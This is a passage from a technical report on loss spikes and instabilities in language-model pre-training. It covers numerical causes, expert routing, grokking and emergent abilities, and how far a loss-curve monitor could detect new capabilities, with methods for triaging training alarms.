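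The spike shows that the logits have become too large. Chen and colleagues found no pattern in the tokens that failed or in the context changes that repaired them, and the affected tokens did not point to a subject that the model was learning or forgetting.

### Rounding errors and late divergence

Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure, which they call a "time-bomb" spike, in which training diverges after appearing healthy for a long time. To produce it, they trained small models for much longer than usual. Models with 404 million weights were trained on 96 billion tokens, about 240 per weight, and models with 28 million weights on 16 billion, about 570 per weight. Around 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. All the models had QK-norm, which ruled out attention logits as the cause.

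The failure begins with the optimizer. The gradients for the output vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary add up to zero. Adam rescales each gradient according to its past values, which differ between common and rare tokens, so the resulting updates no longer add up to zero. The average output vector therefore drifts, and the output logits drift with it.

With exact arithmetic, shifting all the logits by the same amount would be harmless, because it doesn't change the probabilities. But large models usually do these calculations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose precision falls as the numbers grow. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. For example, two logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both shift down by 1,025, they both round to −1,024, so the probabilities become 50% and 50% and no later step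 can recover the difference.

The team tested whether rounding causes the divergence by varying the precision of only the output layer in the 28-million-parameter models. A run counted as a failure if, in the second half of training, the loss was at least 0.01 nats above its lowest value so far for three evaluations in a row. The table gives the number of failures at each peak learning rate, with a dash where there are no results. "Mixed" means the computer stores the weights in 32 bits and calculates in 16.

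| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| Mixed | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 16-bit throughout | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, every 16-bit and mixed-precision run failed, but no 32-bit run did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between rounding errors and spikes, because the team deliberately varied the precision.

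Rounding can also corrupt the gradient of the loss, so the team ran a second experiment with a corrected version of that calculation. The correction delayed the failures, but all five runs with a 16-bit output layer still diverged because the logits had already lost precision before the corrected step.

Computing the output layer in 32 bits is the most direct remedy but also the slowest. The proposed alternative is to train that layer with SGD with momentum, a simpler optimizer that does not rescale each weight separately. This change, z-loss, and subtracting the average output vector after every step each kept the rounding error small and prevented the divergence in the 28-million-parameter models.

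These divergences carry no information about new abilities, but they can hide them. In one pair of 404-million-parameter runs, the losses were almost the same for most of training. Then the run with the higher learning rate stopped improving and its loss rose steadily, which could easily have hidden a small gain in a single skill. A short trial run can't rule out the problem, because the 28-million-parameter runs that stopped early showed no severe symptoms.

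There is little reason to think the severe spikes in the K2-Horizon runs were time bombs. Those models used mixed precision, but their learning rates were at most 0.0008, and the small mixed-precision models had no failures at learning rates of 0.01 or below. K2-Horizon also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Chen and colleagues found that weight decay delays this kind of failure, and they did their long runs without it.

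### The scale of embeddings and residual connections

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which starts as the token's embedding. Each block adds its output to this vector through a residual connection. A block normalizes the vector before using it, usually by dividing it by its root mean square.

Normalization divides by the size of the embedding, so halving the embeddings doubles the effect of a given change in them and doubles the gradients flowing back through that step. Very small embeddings can therefore produce very large gradients. If the blocks add too much to the vector, it grows from layer to layer. Farid cites Takase and colleagues (2023), who derived conditions on the scale of embeddings and residual connections that can prevent spikes.

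Wortsman and colleagues found direct evidence that the residual part matters in experiments that simulated training with 8-bit numbers. Their image-text models diverged with no remedy, with gradient clipping, or with normalized queries and keys. Training succeeded when they multiplied each block's output by adjustable factors that started at zero. The blocks therefore added nothing at first, and the vectors in later layers stayed small. 8-bit training is especially sensitive to large values, so this remedy might make less difference at higher precision.

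The normalization step also affects stability. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of 162-million-parameter models. The models in each pair differed only in whether this step included learnable scaling factors. All five models without the factors had short spikes, and all five with them trained smoothly.

The K2 Team modified the step differently for four of its models, splitting each vector into groups and normalizing each group separately. This lowers the maximum size of any single element, for example from about 72 to 36 in the 32B model. The team reports that the change substantially improved stability, but the production runs do not isolate its effect. The 7B model was unstable with grouped normalization, and the 0.9B model was stable without it.

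Spikes of this kind depend heavily on choices engineers make before training starts, so they are poor evidence of anything the model has learned.

### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router sends each token only to the highest-scoring experts. In the largest K2-Horizon model, these are 8 of the 192 in each expert layer. If a tiny update swaps the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts, a different set of experts processes the token, and the output can jump.

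DeepSeek's engineers saw loss spikes while training DeepSeek-V4, and the spikes kept returning after rollbacks. They linked the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. To stop the spikes, they chose the experts using a slightly older copy of the weights, so that the routing no longer reacted immediately to each update, and capped the extreme values. They found that this worked but could not fully explain why.

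The 36B K2-Horizon model uses a mixture-of-experts design and spiked far less often than the dense 3.7B model, so having experts does not by itself make a model unstable.

A change in routing changes how a model processes text, so it could in principle occur as the model forms a new skill. It could also happen only because two experts had nearly equal scores. A jump in the loss looks the same in both cases, and routing can also fail without any jump, as it did in Trinity Large.

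### Bad batches or a vulnerable model

Engineers often respond to a spike by skipping the batches around it. This worked for PaLM, where the spikes did not return. But when Google's team later started from a different checkpoint and trained the model on the skipped batches, there were no spikes. Molybog and colleagues point out that the data alone was therefore not the cause, and that the spikes required both those batches and a particular state of the model.

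The largest K2-Horizon model failed repeatedly in one stretch of training, and five of the six replays that reached the point of the earlier spike spiked there again. A resumed run starts with the same weights and optimizer state and normally reads the same batches, so it should behave almost identically. Tiny rounding differences between runs on many GPUs may explain why the exact step of the spike varied and why one replay did not spike there.

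These replays can't show whether the data or the model's state caused the failures, because both were presumably the same each time. The deeper rollback that ended the failures is more informative, because the model then followed a slightly different path for about 3,500 steps before it reached the same point. If it trained on the same batches there, as seems likely, only its state had changed.

The new state was healthy only briefly before spikes returned. The K2 Team deliberately lets its monitoring program resume from the same checkpoint repeatedly. If the run keeps failing at the same step, the engineers suspect the checkpoint itself and decide how far to go back.

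Chen and colleagues tested batch-skipping in small models. Their program skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the loss over the last 1,000 steps, and restored the optimizer's state from one or two steps earlier. This only postponed the spikes, which soon appeared on other batches.

That result need not contradict PaLM's, because the two procedures are quite different. The PaLM run restarted from 100 steps earlier and then skipped hundreds of batches, which let the model take a different path away from the spike. Going back one or two steps leaves the weights almost unchanged. The small models also trained at very high learning rates, which may have kept them prone to spikes throughout.

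In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) trained two language models on the same batches in the same order, but with different random starting weights. The ordinary ups and downs of the loss matched, but the spikes could come at different steps. If certain batches were bad enough to cause a spike in any model, the two would have spiked together. Tian and Paquette could also predict from a saved checkpoint whether the model was prone to spikes, by simulating how its layers would respond to further training.

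The evidence therefore favours the view that a batch triggers a spike in a model that is already vulnerable. In Molybog and colleagues' theory, an unusual batch is dangerous only after some layers have stopped changing. Similarly, a gradient that causes a spike when Adam's average v lags behind would be harmless if v were up to date. So a spike is not evidence that its batch was especially new or instructive, and an analyst who searches the batch for clues to what the model was learning will probably find ordinary text.

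### How far small models explain large runs

Few teams can afford to repeat a large run with one setting changed, so researchers usually reproduce spikes in small models by raising the learning rate. Earlier work reproduced the growth of both attention logits and output logits this way, and Chen and colleagues used the method on models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights. But in their mixed-precision runs, time bombs appeared only at learning rates of 0.03 and above, more than 35 times the peak rate of any K2-Horizon model. They acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to spikes that arise naturally in larger models.

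Molybog and colleagues studied very large runs directly because spikes in small models may have different causes and fixes. However, they could mostly only observe these runs, not intervene in them. Their theory explains what they saw in the 546-billion-parameter model, but other theories might explain it too.

Farid regards it as an open question whether the spikes of large runs resemble the simple two-weight example at all. That example recovers because its curvature changes as the weights move. Tian and Paquette showed that a model with constant curvature can also spike and recover, which many researchers had thought impossible. They trained a form of linear regression on small random batches. The loss spiked at learning rates just below the point of divergence when a few directions in the data accounted for most of the variation, but it diverged without spiking first when the variation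 was spread more evenly.

The K2 Team's hypothesis that a constant learning rate leads to late spikes is compatible with almost all of these mechanisms, since a high rate makes every update larger. For the same reason, if lowering the learning rate stops the spikes, that is little evidence of what caused them. Fixes that act on one part of the model give better evidence, but large runs usually combine several of them from the start, which makes their effects hard to separate.

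To identify what caused a particular spike in a large run, engineers would need measurements from the steps just before it, including the size of the logits, the rounding error in the output layer, and the ratio of each layer's gradients to Adam's averages. The loss curve alone would not be enough, because it would be consistent with most of the explanations.

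## How new abilities show in the loss, and how many would be missed

Anyone who ignores rises in the loss and watches for unexpected falls needs to know what a fall caused by learning looks like. Researchers have documented two clear examples in language models. Both happened early in training, and in both the new skill helped the model predict a large share of text. Most skills help with far less text, and simple arithmetic suggests that the falls they cause would be too small to distinguish from ordinary noise in the loss.

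### Induction heads and the early bump

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads, which draw information from earlier tokens in different ways. An induction head has learned to continue a repeated pattern, with help from a head in an earlier layer. For example, if a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and each word is one token, the induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" next.

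1. At every position, the earlier head copies in information about the token just before. The position of "Dursley" therefore carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for a position whose preceding token was "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and attends to it.
3. The head raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers can therefore detect induction heads by repeating a random sequence of tokens in the model's input and checking where each head attends.

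Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how well each model used its context by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Early on, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the advantage grew to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also has a "bump" there, the only part of training where the decline in loss sped up instead of slowing down.

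Several experiments connect the induction heads to the improvement. Models with a single layer can't build the two-step circuit, and their loss curves had no bump. The team changed the architecture so that each position also carried information about the previous token, which lets a single layer build the circuit. With this change, one-layer models learned to use their context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their ability to learn from context.

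The evidence is weaker for large models. The team did not remove heads from its largest models, and it had only about 15 checkpoints of each, so two changes that happened at different times could seem simultaneous. Another change in the same period, such as the model first learning to combine its layers, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

Some predictions got worse during the bump. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Such worse predictions offset part of the improvement elsewhere, so the total loss fell by less than it would have from the improved predictions alone.

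The bump comes at different points in different models, so a monitor can't simply look up when to expect it. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, put the change at around 64 million tokens in their own small models and around 2 billion in the Pythia models. Changing the batch size moved it, so the timing depends on the number of updates as well as the number of tokens. In the largest K2-Horizon model, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would correspond to steps 75 to 150, before the first regular checkpoint. Because the model had received so few updates by then, it probably formed its induction heads later, but perhaps still during the 4,500-step warmup, when the loss falls steeply anyway.

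The order of early learning is more regular than its timing. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared over 1,400 checkpoints, including some from non-transformer models. All the models first predicted words largely from their frequency, then from the preceding word, then from longer and longer sequences. An analyst could use this order to judge whether a model is developing normally early in training, but it doesn't help with abilities that appear much later.

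### The drop in loss when BERT learns syntax

The second example is BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained several copies and found a steep drop in each one's loss, spanning 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

During the drop, some attention heads abruptly specialized in grammatical relations, for instance by linking an adjective to its noun. The team measured this by checking how often the best head for each relation attended most strongly to the right word. Shortly afterwards, still during the drop, the models began to improve on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Because the specialization came first, it is a possible precursor of the ability.

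To test whether the structure was necessary, the team added a term to the loss that penalized attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty applied throughout training, the heads did not specialize and the models never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities.

The loss of these suppressed models also had a bend, at around 6,000 steps. The team attributes it to a different strategy, which the models learned sooner because syntax no longer competed with it. For anyone monitoring grammar, these were in effect blocked runs, so an alarm at the bend would have been false. A bend in the loss can show that a model has learned something widely useful, but not what it has learned.

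The team's rule for dating a transition also has to be adapted before a monitor can use it. For a measurement f and an interval Δ, it chooses the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the point where the slope changes most. The first bracket contains a measurement from Δ steps in the future. With the team's example of Δ = 5,000, a monitor would learn about a bend at least 5,000 steps late. The formula also picks out a point in every curve, even one without a transition, so a monitor would need a minimum size for the bend as well.

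In the best-known study of a visible transition, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues planned runs of a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, because they excluded everything recorded after training became numerically unstable in any of the copies. The study therefore doesn't cover anything the models learned later.

### Grokking and slingshots

In grokking, a model suddenly becomes good at unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples perfectly. Researchers discovered it in small models trained on arithmetic puzzles, such as division modulo 97. By the time the model generalizes, its training loss is close to zero and has almost no room to fall, so a monitor that looks for falls in the training loss will miss the transition, however sensitive it is. The loss on held-out examples would reveal it.

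Grokking is also the setting where loss spikes do accompany learning. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described recurring spikes, which they called slingshots, in models that grok. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, reproduced them in the division task and found that test accuracy rose with each spike until it reached 100% after 500,000 steps.

The spikes come from rounding, through a sequence that Liu and colleagues describe. The models calculate in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, so adding a number to another that is more than eight million times larger leaves the larger number unchanged.

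1. Once the model has fitted its examples, the logit of the right answer keeps pulling ahead of the others. When its lead exceeds about 16, the exponentials of the other logits are too small to change the sum in the softmax.
2. The computed probability of the right answer is now exactly 1, and the gradient for its logit is exactly zero. The wrong answers still receive tiny gradients.
3. These gradients should add up to zero but no longer do. The average output vector begins to drift, and so do the vectors that feed the output layer, in the opposite direction. Each drift accelerates the other, and both grow exponentially.
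4. Eventually the right answer's lead drops below 16 on some examples, and its gradient reappears. Adam's running averages have become so small by then that the next update is far too large, and the model is thrown back to random guessing.

The numbers for the last step follow from Adam's formula. The team estimates that the typical gradient rises from 0.000000003 to about 0.00000012. With a learning rate of 0.001, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, this produces an update of about 0.0004, roughly 40 times the usual update of around 0.00001 before a spike. The team observed updates of this size.

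Two interventions support the explanation. Computing only the loss in 64 bits eliminated the spikes, and so did a correction that forced the gradients to add up to zero. (These are different from the late divergences that Chen and colleagues traced to rounding in the output layer, though a drifting average output vector plays a part in both.)

The reason accuracy rises with the spikes is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that each spike pushes the model out of a state in which it had stopped learning. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a similar explanation, but also notes that models can grok without slingshots. This kind of learning therefore doesn't need a spike, even in the small models where the two occur together.

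There is little reason to expect slingshots in a large language model. They require nearly all the examples to reach the rounding limit at once, which is unlikely when each step uses a different batch. In an image classifier trained on small batches, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero after a million steps, and no slingshot occurred. Liu and colleagues also trained a language model with 110 million weights. About 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had zero loss, many of them in stock phrases such as "example.org". Computing the loss more precisely made this model's logits grow faster, the opposite of what the slingshot theory suggests.

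A large model could still grok a single skill. Language models usually have much left to learn from their training text, but they may have fitted some patterns in it, such as addition, long before the rest. The total loss would then be far from zero, but the part from addition would be very small.

### Why most abilities would be invisible

Olsson and colleagues remark that the arrival of arithmetic would be "microscopic on the loss curve". The loss is an average over all tokens, so its change is

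drop in total loss = share of tokens affected × improvement on those tokens.

Suppose a new ability helps with one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 2 nats, which makes the correct token about seven times as probable. The average loss over all tokens falls by 0.0002 nats.

To see such a drop, a monitor has to find it among the ordinary fluctuations. In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, judging by the mild single-step spike described earlier, the usual scatter from step to step was about 0.012 nats, or 60 times the drop. Averaging over many steps reduces the scatter. If a monitor compares the average loss of n steps before the transition with that of n steps after it, the standard error of the difference is 0.012 × √(2/n). Requiring the drop to be at least five standard errors gives

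n = 2 × (5 × 0.012 / drop)².

For a drop of 0.0002, n is 180,000, so the two windows together cover 360,000 of the run's 450,000 steps. The table gives the result for other abilities, again with an improvement of 2 nats.

| Share of tokens affected | Drop in total loss (nats) | Steps needed in each window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 180,000 |
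| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00002 | 18,000,000 |

Narrow abilities are much harder to detect because the number of steps needed grows with the square of the dilution. Lowering the detection threshold to two standard errors would reduce the 180,000 steps to 28,800, but it would also cause many more false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the noise is independent from one step to the next. If neighbouring steps tend to be high or low together, each adds less information and the windows have to be longer. The calculation also assumes that the loss would otherwise have stayed level, but it fell by about 0.03 nats over the last 190,000 steps of pre-training, or 150 times the drop in question. To find the drop with windows of 180,000 steps, the monitor would have to predict the ordinary decline with an error of less than 1%.

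That smooth decline could even consist of abrupt transitions, though nobody knows whether it does. If 150 abilities had each lowered the loss by 0.0002 nats, about one every 1,300 steps, the total drop would be the same 0.03 nats and the curve would look the same.

### Measuring the right tokens

Much of this difficulty comes from using the training loss, which the program computes on a new batch at every step. Some batches are harder than others, and the losses of Tian and Paquette's two models rose and fell together, which suggests that differences between batches cause most of the ordinary scatter. A developer can remove that part of the scatter by testing the model on the same held-out text every time.

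Without the noise from the batches, an abrupt change would be easier to see. Late in pre-training, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model fell by an average of about 0.00004 nats per 250 steps. A drop of 0.0002 between two neighbouring checkpoints would be five times that. Whether it would stand out depends on how much the loss on a fixed text fluctuates as the weights change, which the published figures do not include.

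Measuring the loss only on the relevant tokens helps far more, because it removes the dilution. One token in 10,000 is about 3,360 tokens in a batch of 33.6 million. If the losses on these tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, an assumed but generous figure, their average has a standard error of about 0.05 nats. An improvement of 2 nats would then be obvious from one step before the transition and one step after it, whereas establishing it from the total loss would take 360,000 steps.

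However, the developer has to know in advance which tokens to measure. That is easy for copying or three-digit addition but hard for an ability nobody has thought of. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find the groups of tokens automatically. Their method divides each change in the loss by token and by the direction in which the weights moved, then groups tokens whose loss fell at the same time because of movement in the same direction.

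They first tested it on a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The average loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves revealed the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1, and no group had its sharpest change after step 1,000. With the new method, one group consisted almost entirely of sums that required carrying, and 36% of the groups had their sharpest change after the average loss had levelled off. A model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for points of grammar. In some directions, one group of tokens improved while a related group got worse, so part of the change cancelled out in the total.

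The result is good evidence that abrupt learning can occur while the loss curve stays smooth, at least in small models. The method would be hard to use as a monitor during training, because it needs very frequent measurements (every 20 steps in the addition experiment) and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. It also chooses its directions using data from the whole run, including the end. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models would need a version that uses less compute and fewer checkpoints, which would give a weaker signal.

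Simpler divisions can also work if the researcher knows what to look for. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) studied how Pythia models learn to match verbs to their subjects when another noun comes between them, as in "the key to the cabinets is". Separating the test sentences by type revealed a series of small breakthroughs in plain accuracy, roughly in order of the distance between subject and verb.

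### Large changes in test scores without a spike

The largest changes in performance that *K2-Horizon* reports without a matching change in the loss are drops. At 20,000 steps into the first stage of mid-training, the paper's 3.7-billion-parameter model had lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There was no corresponding loss spike. By the next tested checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop.

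The 375-billion model had similar but milder dips on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. They occurred in the last stage of mid-training. Again, the training loss did not change noticeably, and the scores recovered at the next checkpoint.

These were temporary drops in measured performance, so they are not examples of missed capability transitions. *K2-Horizon* gives no cause for them. The model may have kept the underlying knowledge, since a temporary change in how it wrote its answers could lower several scores at once. Benchmark scores are also noisy, though a swing of 28 points is very large. The published comparison plots the training loss only at the tested checkpoints, so a reader would need the full logs to look for a brief disturbance between them.

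Still, the episode is direct evidence from a large, modern run that a model's test performance can change a great deal while its loss looks normal. The 28-point drop was not visible in the loss, so a gain of the same size might not be either.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether abilities arrive abruptly. That year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and pointed out that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their definition compares finished models of different sizes, whereas a monitor follows one model during training.

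Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. At p = 0.5 that is 0.1%, at 0.8 it is 11%, and at 0.95 it is 60%. A steady rise in p can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Quanta Magazine describes the team's own example, addition, in which larger models got more of the digits right. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

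Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by following three models, the largest with 32 billion weights, as they trained on trillions of tokens. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and math problems in English and Chinese, all three models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then their scores climbed. Models of different sizes had nearly the same score at the same loss.

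Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they replaced all-or-nothing accuracy on the examination questions with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score without gaining any knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75.

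If abilities depend on loss thresholds, a monitor could raise an alarm as the loss approaches a threshold. But the threshold of 2.2 holds only for one dataset, tokenizer and architecture. It doesn't apply to the largest K2-Horizon model, which spent most of its pre-training near 1 nat on different data. To find a threshold, a developer would also need earlier models that had crossed it, and none exist for an ability that no model has yet had. The K2-Horizon dips also show that two checkpoints with almost the same loss can have very different scores.

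The thresholds also don't show that the gains were abrupt in the sense that matters to someone monitoring a training run. Scores rose gradually once the loss had passed 2.2. Du and colleagues tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart, equivalent to about 1,300 training steps of the largest K2-Horizon model, so they could not have told a jump within a few hundred steps from a steady rise between two tests.

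*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) presents both positions and adds a third, which attributes many apparent new abilities to in-context learning, the skill that induction heads support. Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all of them. Some of the remaining jumps appear when researchers train the same model several times with different random seeds and the results fall into two clusters, one with the ability and one without. Hardly any run falls in between, so a monitor watching a single run may not see the gradual rise that the average over all the runs can show.

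There is fairly strong evidence that some jumps during training are real. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that BERT's transitions persisted with continuous measures. Howe's copying test also used a continuous unit, the nat, and still showed a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints. The scoring method probably explains many other reported jumps, especially when long answers have to be entirely correct.

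But even a jump that comes only from scoring can matter. Someone who needs a working program needs all of it to be right, and in the ten-token example the chance of that rises from 11% to 60% as p goes from 0.8 to 0.95. The loss on those tokens falls by only 0.17 nats, far less than the 2 nats assumed in the calculation above. If they make up one token in 10,000, that calculation now requires more than 20 million steps in each window. In such a case a developer can do better by tracking p itself, which rises slowly enough to extrapolate.

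### What can be said about the missed-signal rate

Nobody has measured a missed-signal rate for a frontier training run, because that would require a list of the transitions that occurred, and no such list exists. The K2-Horizon team, which has published more than most, did not run its tracked benchmarks on its largest model during the first 210,000 steps. It usually keeps milestone checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, so later tests could date most transitions only to within thousands of steps.

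The documented examples are no substitute for such a list. Researchers studied the induction bump partly because it was visible in the loss, and they looked for syntax in BERT where the loss dropped steeply. These two cases would give a catch rate of 100%, but that rate would not account for abilities that emerge without a visible change in the loss curve.

Suppose a monitor compares the average training loss over 250 steps, about the interval between checkpoints in the K2-Horizon runs, with the average over the next 250, and flags a drop only if it is at least five standard errors. With a scatter of 0.012 nats, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is about 0.005 nats. An ability that lowers the loss by 2 nats on the tokens it affects would have to affect at least one token in 370 to be detected. Learning to use context or grammar might affect that many. Skills confined to a specialized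 subject, including many that safety evaluations test for, would most likely affect far fewer.

Such a monitor would therefore probably miss nearly all narrow abilities, but it may miss few very broad ones. Its overall miss rate depends on how many transitions of each kind a run contains, which is unknown. The earlier example with 90 false alarms assumed that the monitor caught four out of five transitions. If it caught only one, its precision would fall from 4% to about 1%.

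## Telling an instability from a fault, a change of data or a new ability

When an alarm goes off, it makes sense to look for the cause of the change in loss by starting with the easiest checks. Reading the engineers' notes takes minutes, and comparing two loss curves takes little longer if the run already records both. By contrast, replaying a stretch of training occupies the whole cluster, and testing a checkpoint for a new skill requires a guess about which skill to test.

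Many of the examples here come from one run, in which Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, trained a model with 32 billion weights in 2025. Marin published an unusually frank account of what went wrong. The run lasted 192,000 steps and used about 6.4 trillion tokens. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept it going on most days.

### What the engineers changed

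The log of interventions is the first thing to check, because a change of data or settings can produce almost any pattern in the loss. If the log records a change at the step where the pattern begins, that change is the most likely cause. An empty log rules out deliberate changes but not accidental ones.

Marin's team reduced the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 at step 18,500, because it had lost one of its four groups of processors and needed a number divisible by three. It went back to 8,192 at step 21,010. At about step 56,400 it lowered the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2, and at step 72,233 it began clipping the optimizer's updates as well. It then accidentally switched off update clipping for a few thousand steps, shortly before the worst instability of the run. A log of intended changes would have omitted this, so the log should record the settings the program actually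 used.

The cause of a rise in loss is harder to identify when several changes are made at once. The loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model rose from 0.88 to 1.10 (an average over the first 100 steps on the new data) when the team changed the data, discarded the optimizer's state and began raising the learning rate again from near zero, which took 1,000 steps.

We can roughly separate these effects. The program computes the loss on a batch before it updates the weights, so the first loss after the change measures the old model on the new data. The learning rate also averaged only about 5% of its peak over the first 100 steps, so the weights probably didn't move far. The new data must account for most of the rise.

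A shift like this can make a fixed threshold useless. *K2-Horizon* describes a monitor that sends a warning if five losses in a row exceed 0.95 and at least one exceeds 0.99. It rolls the run back if ten in a row exceed 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2. Those limits suit a loss of 0.88. After the change of data, the loss started at 1.10 and took 240,000 steps to fall to 0.98, so they would have produced warnings for most of that time. The team says it has to reset the limits whenever the usual loss changes.

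### Direction and duration

A sharp rise in loss that disappears within a few steps rarely needs further investigation. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a model with about 300 billion weights, found that narrow spikes hardly affected performance, while wide ones sometimes lowered benchmark results to nearly the level of random guessing.

*LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes a 65-billion-weight predecessor of K2-V2, suggests why. Spikes usually came with large gradient norms, and clipping scales those gradients down, so the model may change very little. However, some spikes lasted more than 100 steps, and the gradient norm was small at some of those steps, so clipping did not protect the model there. The team saw two major spikes of this kind and rolled back the run to avoid them.

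Sometimes the loss rises and never recovers. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes "irreversible steps" in the loss of MIST, a chemistry model, after which training continued but the model failed to converge. Marin's spike log describes a milder case, which the team called the "Bad Spike", where the loss rose only slightly but did not settle back to its earlier level.

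A change to harder data also raises the loss permanently. How long a shift lasts therefore helps separate harmless events from serious ones, but it doesn't identify the cause of a lasting shift. For someone looking for new abilities, the interesting pattern is a lasting fall in the loss from a steady level.

### Training loss against held-out loss

When the loss on a fixed held-out set changes, the cause must be the model or the way the program runs it. Comparing that loss with the training loss is probably the most informative of the easy checks.

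Near step 190,000, Marin's training loss shifted to a different level and stayed there, while the held-out losses were unaffected. The team had seen this pattern when it changed the data mixture, but this time it had not changed the mixture. It concluded that the text itself had shifted, and suspected its method of shuffling the data.

That method assigned the document at position x in the training order to the index

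p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N,

where N is the number of items in the dataset and a has no common factor with N. Every item then appears exactly once, and the program can compute the order without storing it. But if a is small, neighbouring items in the training order also lie close together in the original files. Take a million documents sorted by website, with a = 7. A batch of 1,000 documents then comes from a stretch of only 7,000, or 0.7% of the collection, and training sweeps through the whole collection from one end to the other. The loss rises and falls with whatever that stretch contains.

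The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the final phase with a better shuffle, a Feistel permutation, which scrambles the digits of each index over several rounds. The shift disappeared. The team had also replaced some of the mathematical text, so the repeat did not fully isolate the effect of the shuffle. Still, the steady held-out loss and the formula's known weakness also suggest that the original shuffle caused the shift.

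If both losses move, the model has changed, but it may not have learned anything new. Changes to OPT-175B's learning rate visibly changed its perplexity on held-out text. A high learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating, and lowering it lets them settle, which usually improves predictions on all kinds of text. An observer who saw only the two loss curves could mistake this improvement for a broad new ability.

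Held-out loss can also show whether a spike did any damage. In *BioMatrix*, Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 304 billion tokens of ordinary text, molecules and proteins. Both had several spikes, mostly in the early and middle parts of training, and both recovered without intervention. The team compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful degradation. They think the most likely trigger was occasional batches with high gradients, caused by mixing such different kinds of data.

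This is good evidence against broad, lasting damage, but much weaker evidence about single skills, because a change in one skill has little effect on the total held-out loss, just as it has little effect on the training loss. The later checkpoint had also trained for longer, so ordinary progress could have hidden slight damage. A stricter comparison would train two branches from the same checkpoint, one with the spike and one without, and test both at the same step.

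### Which tokens and which sources moved

A team that logs the loss separately for each source of data can check whether the mixture explains a shift. The total is

loss = sum over sources of (share of the tokens × loss on that source).

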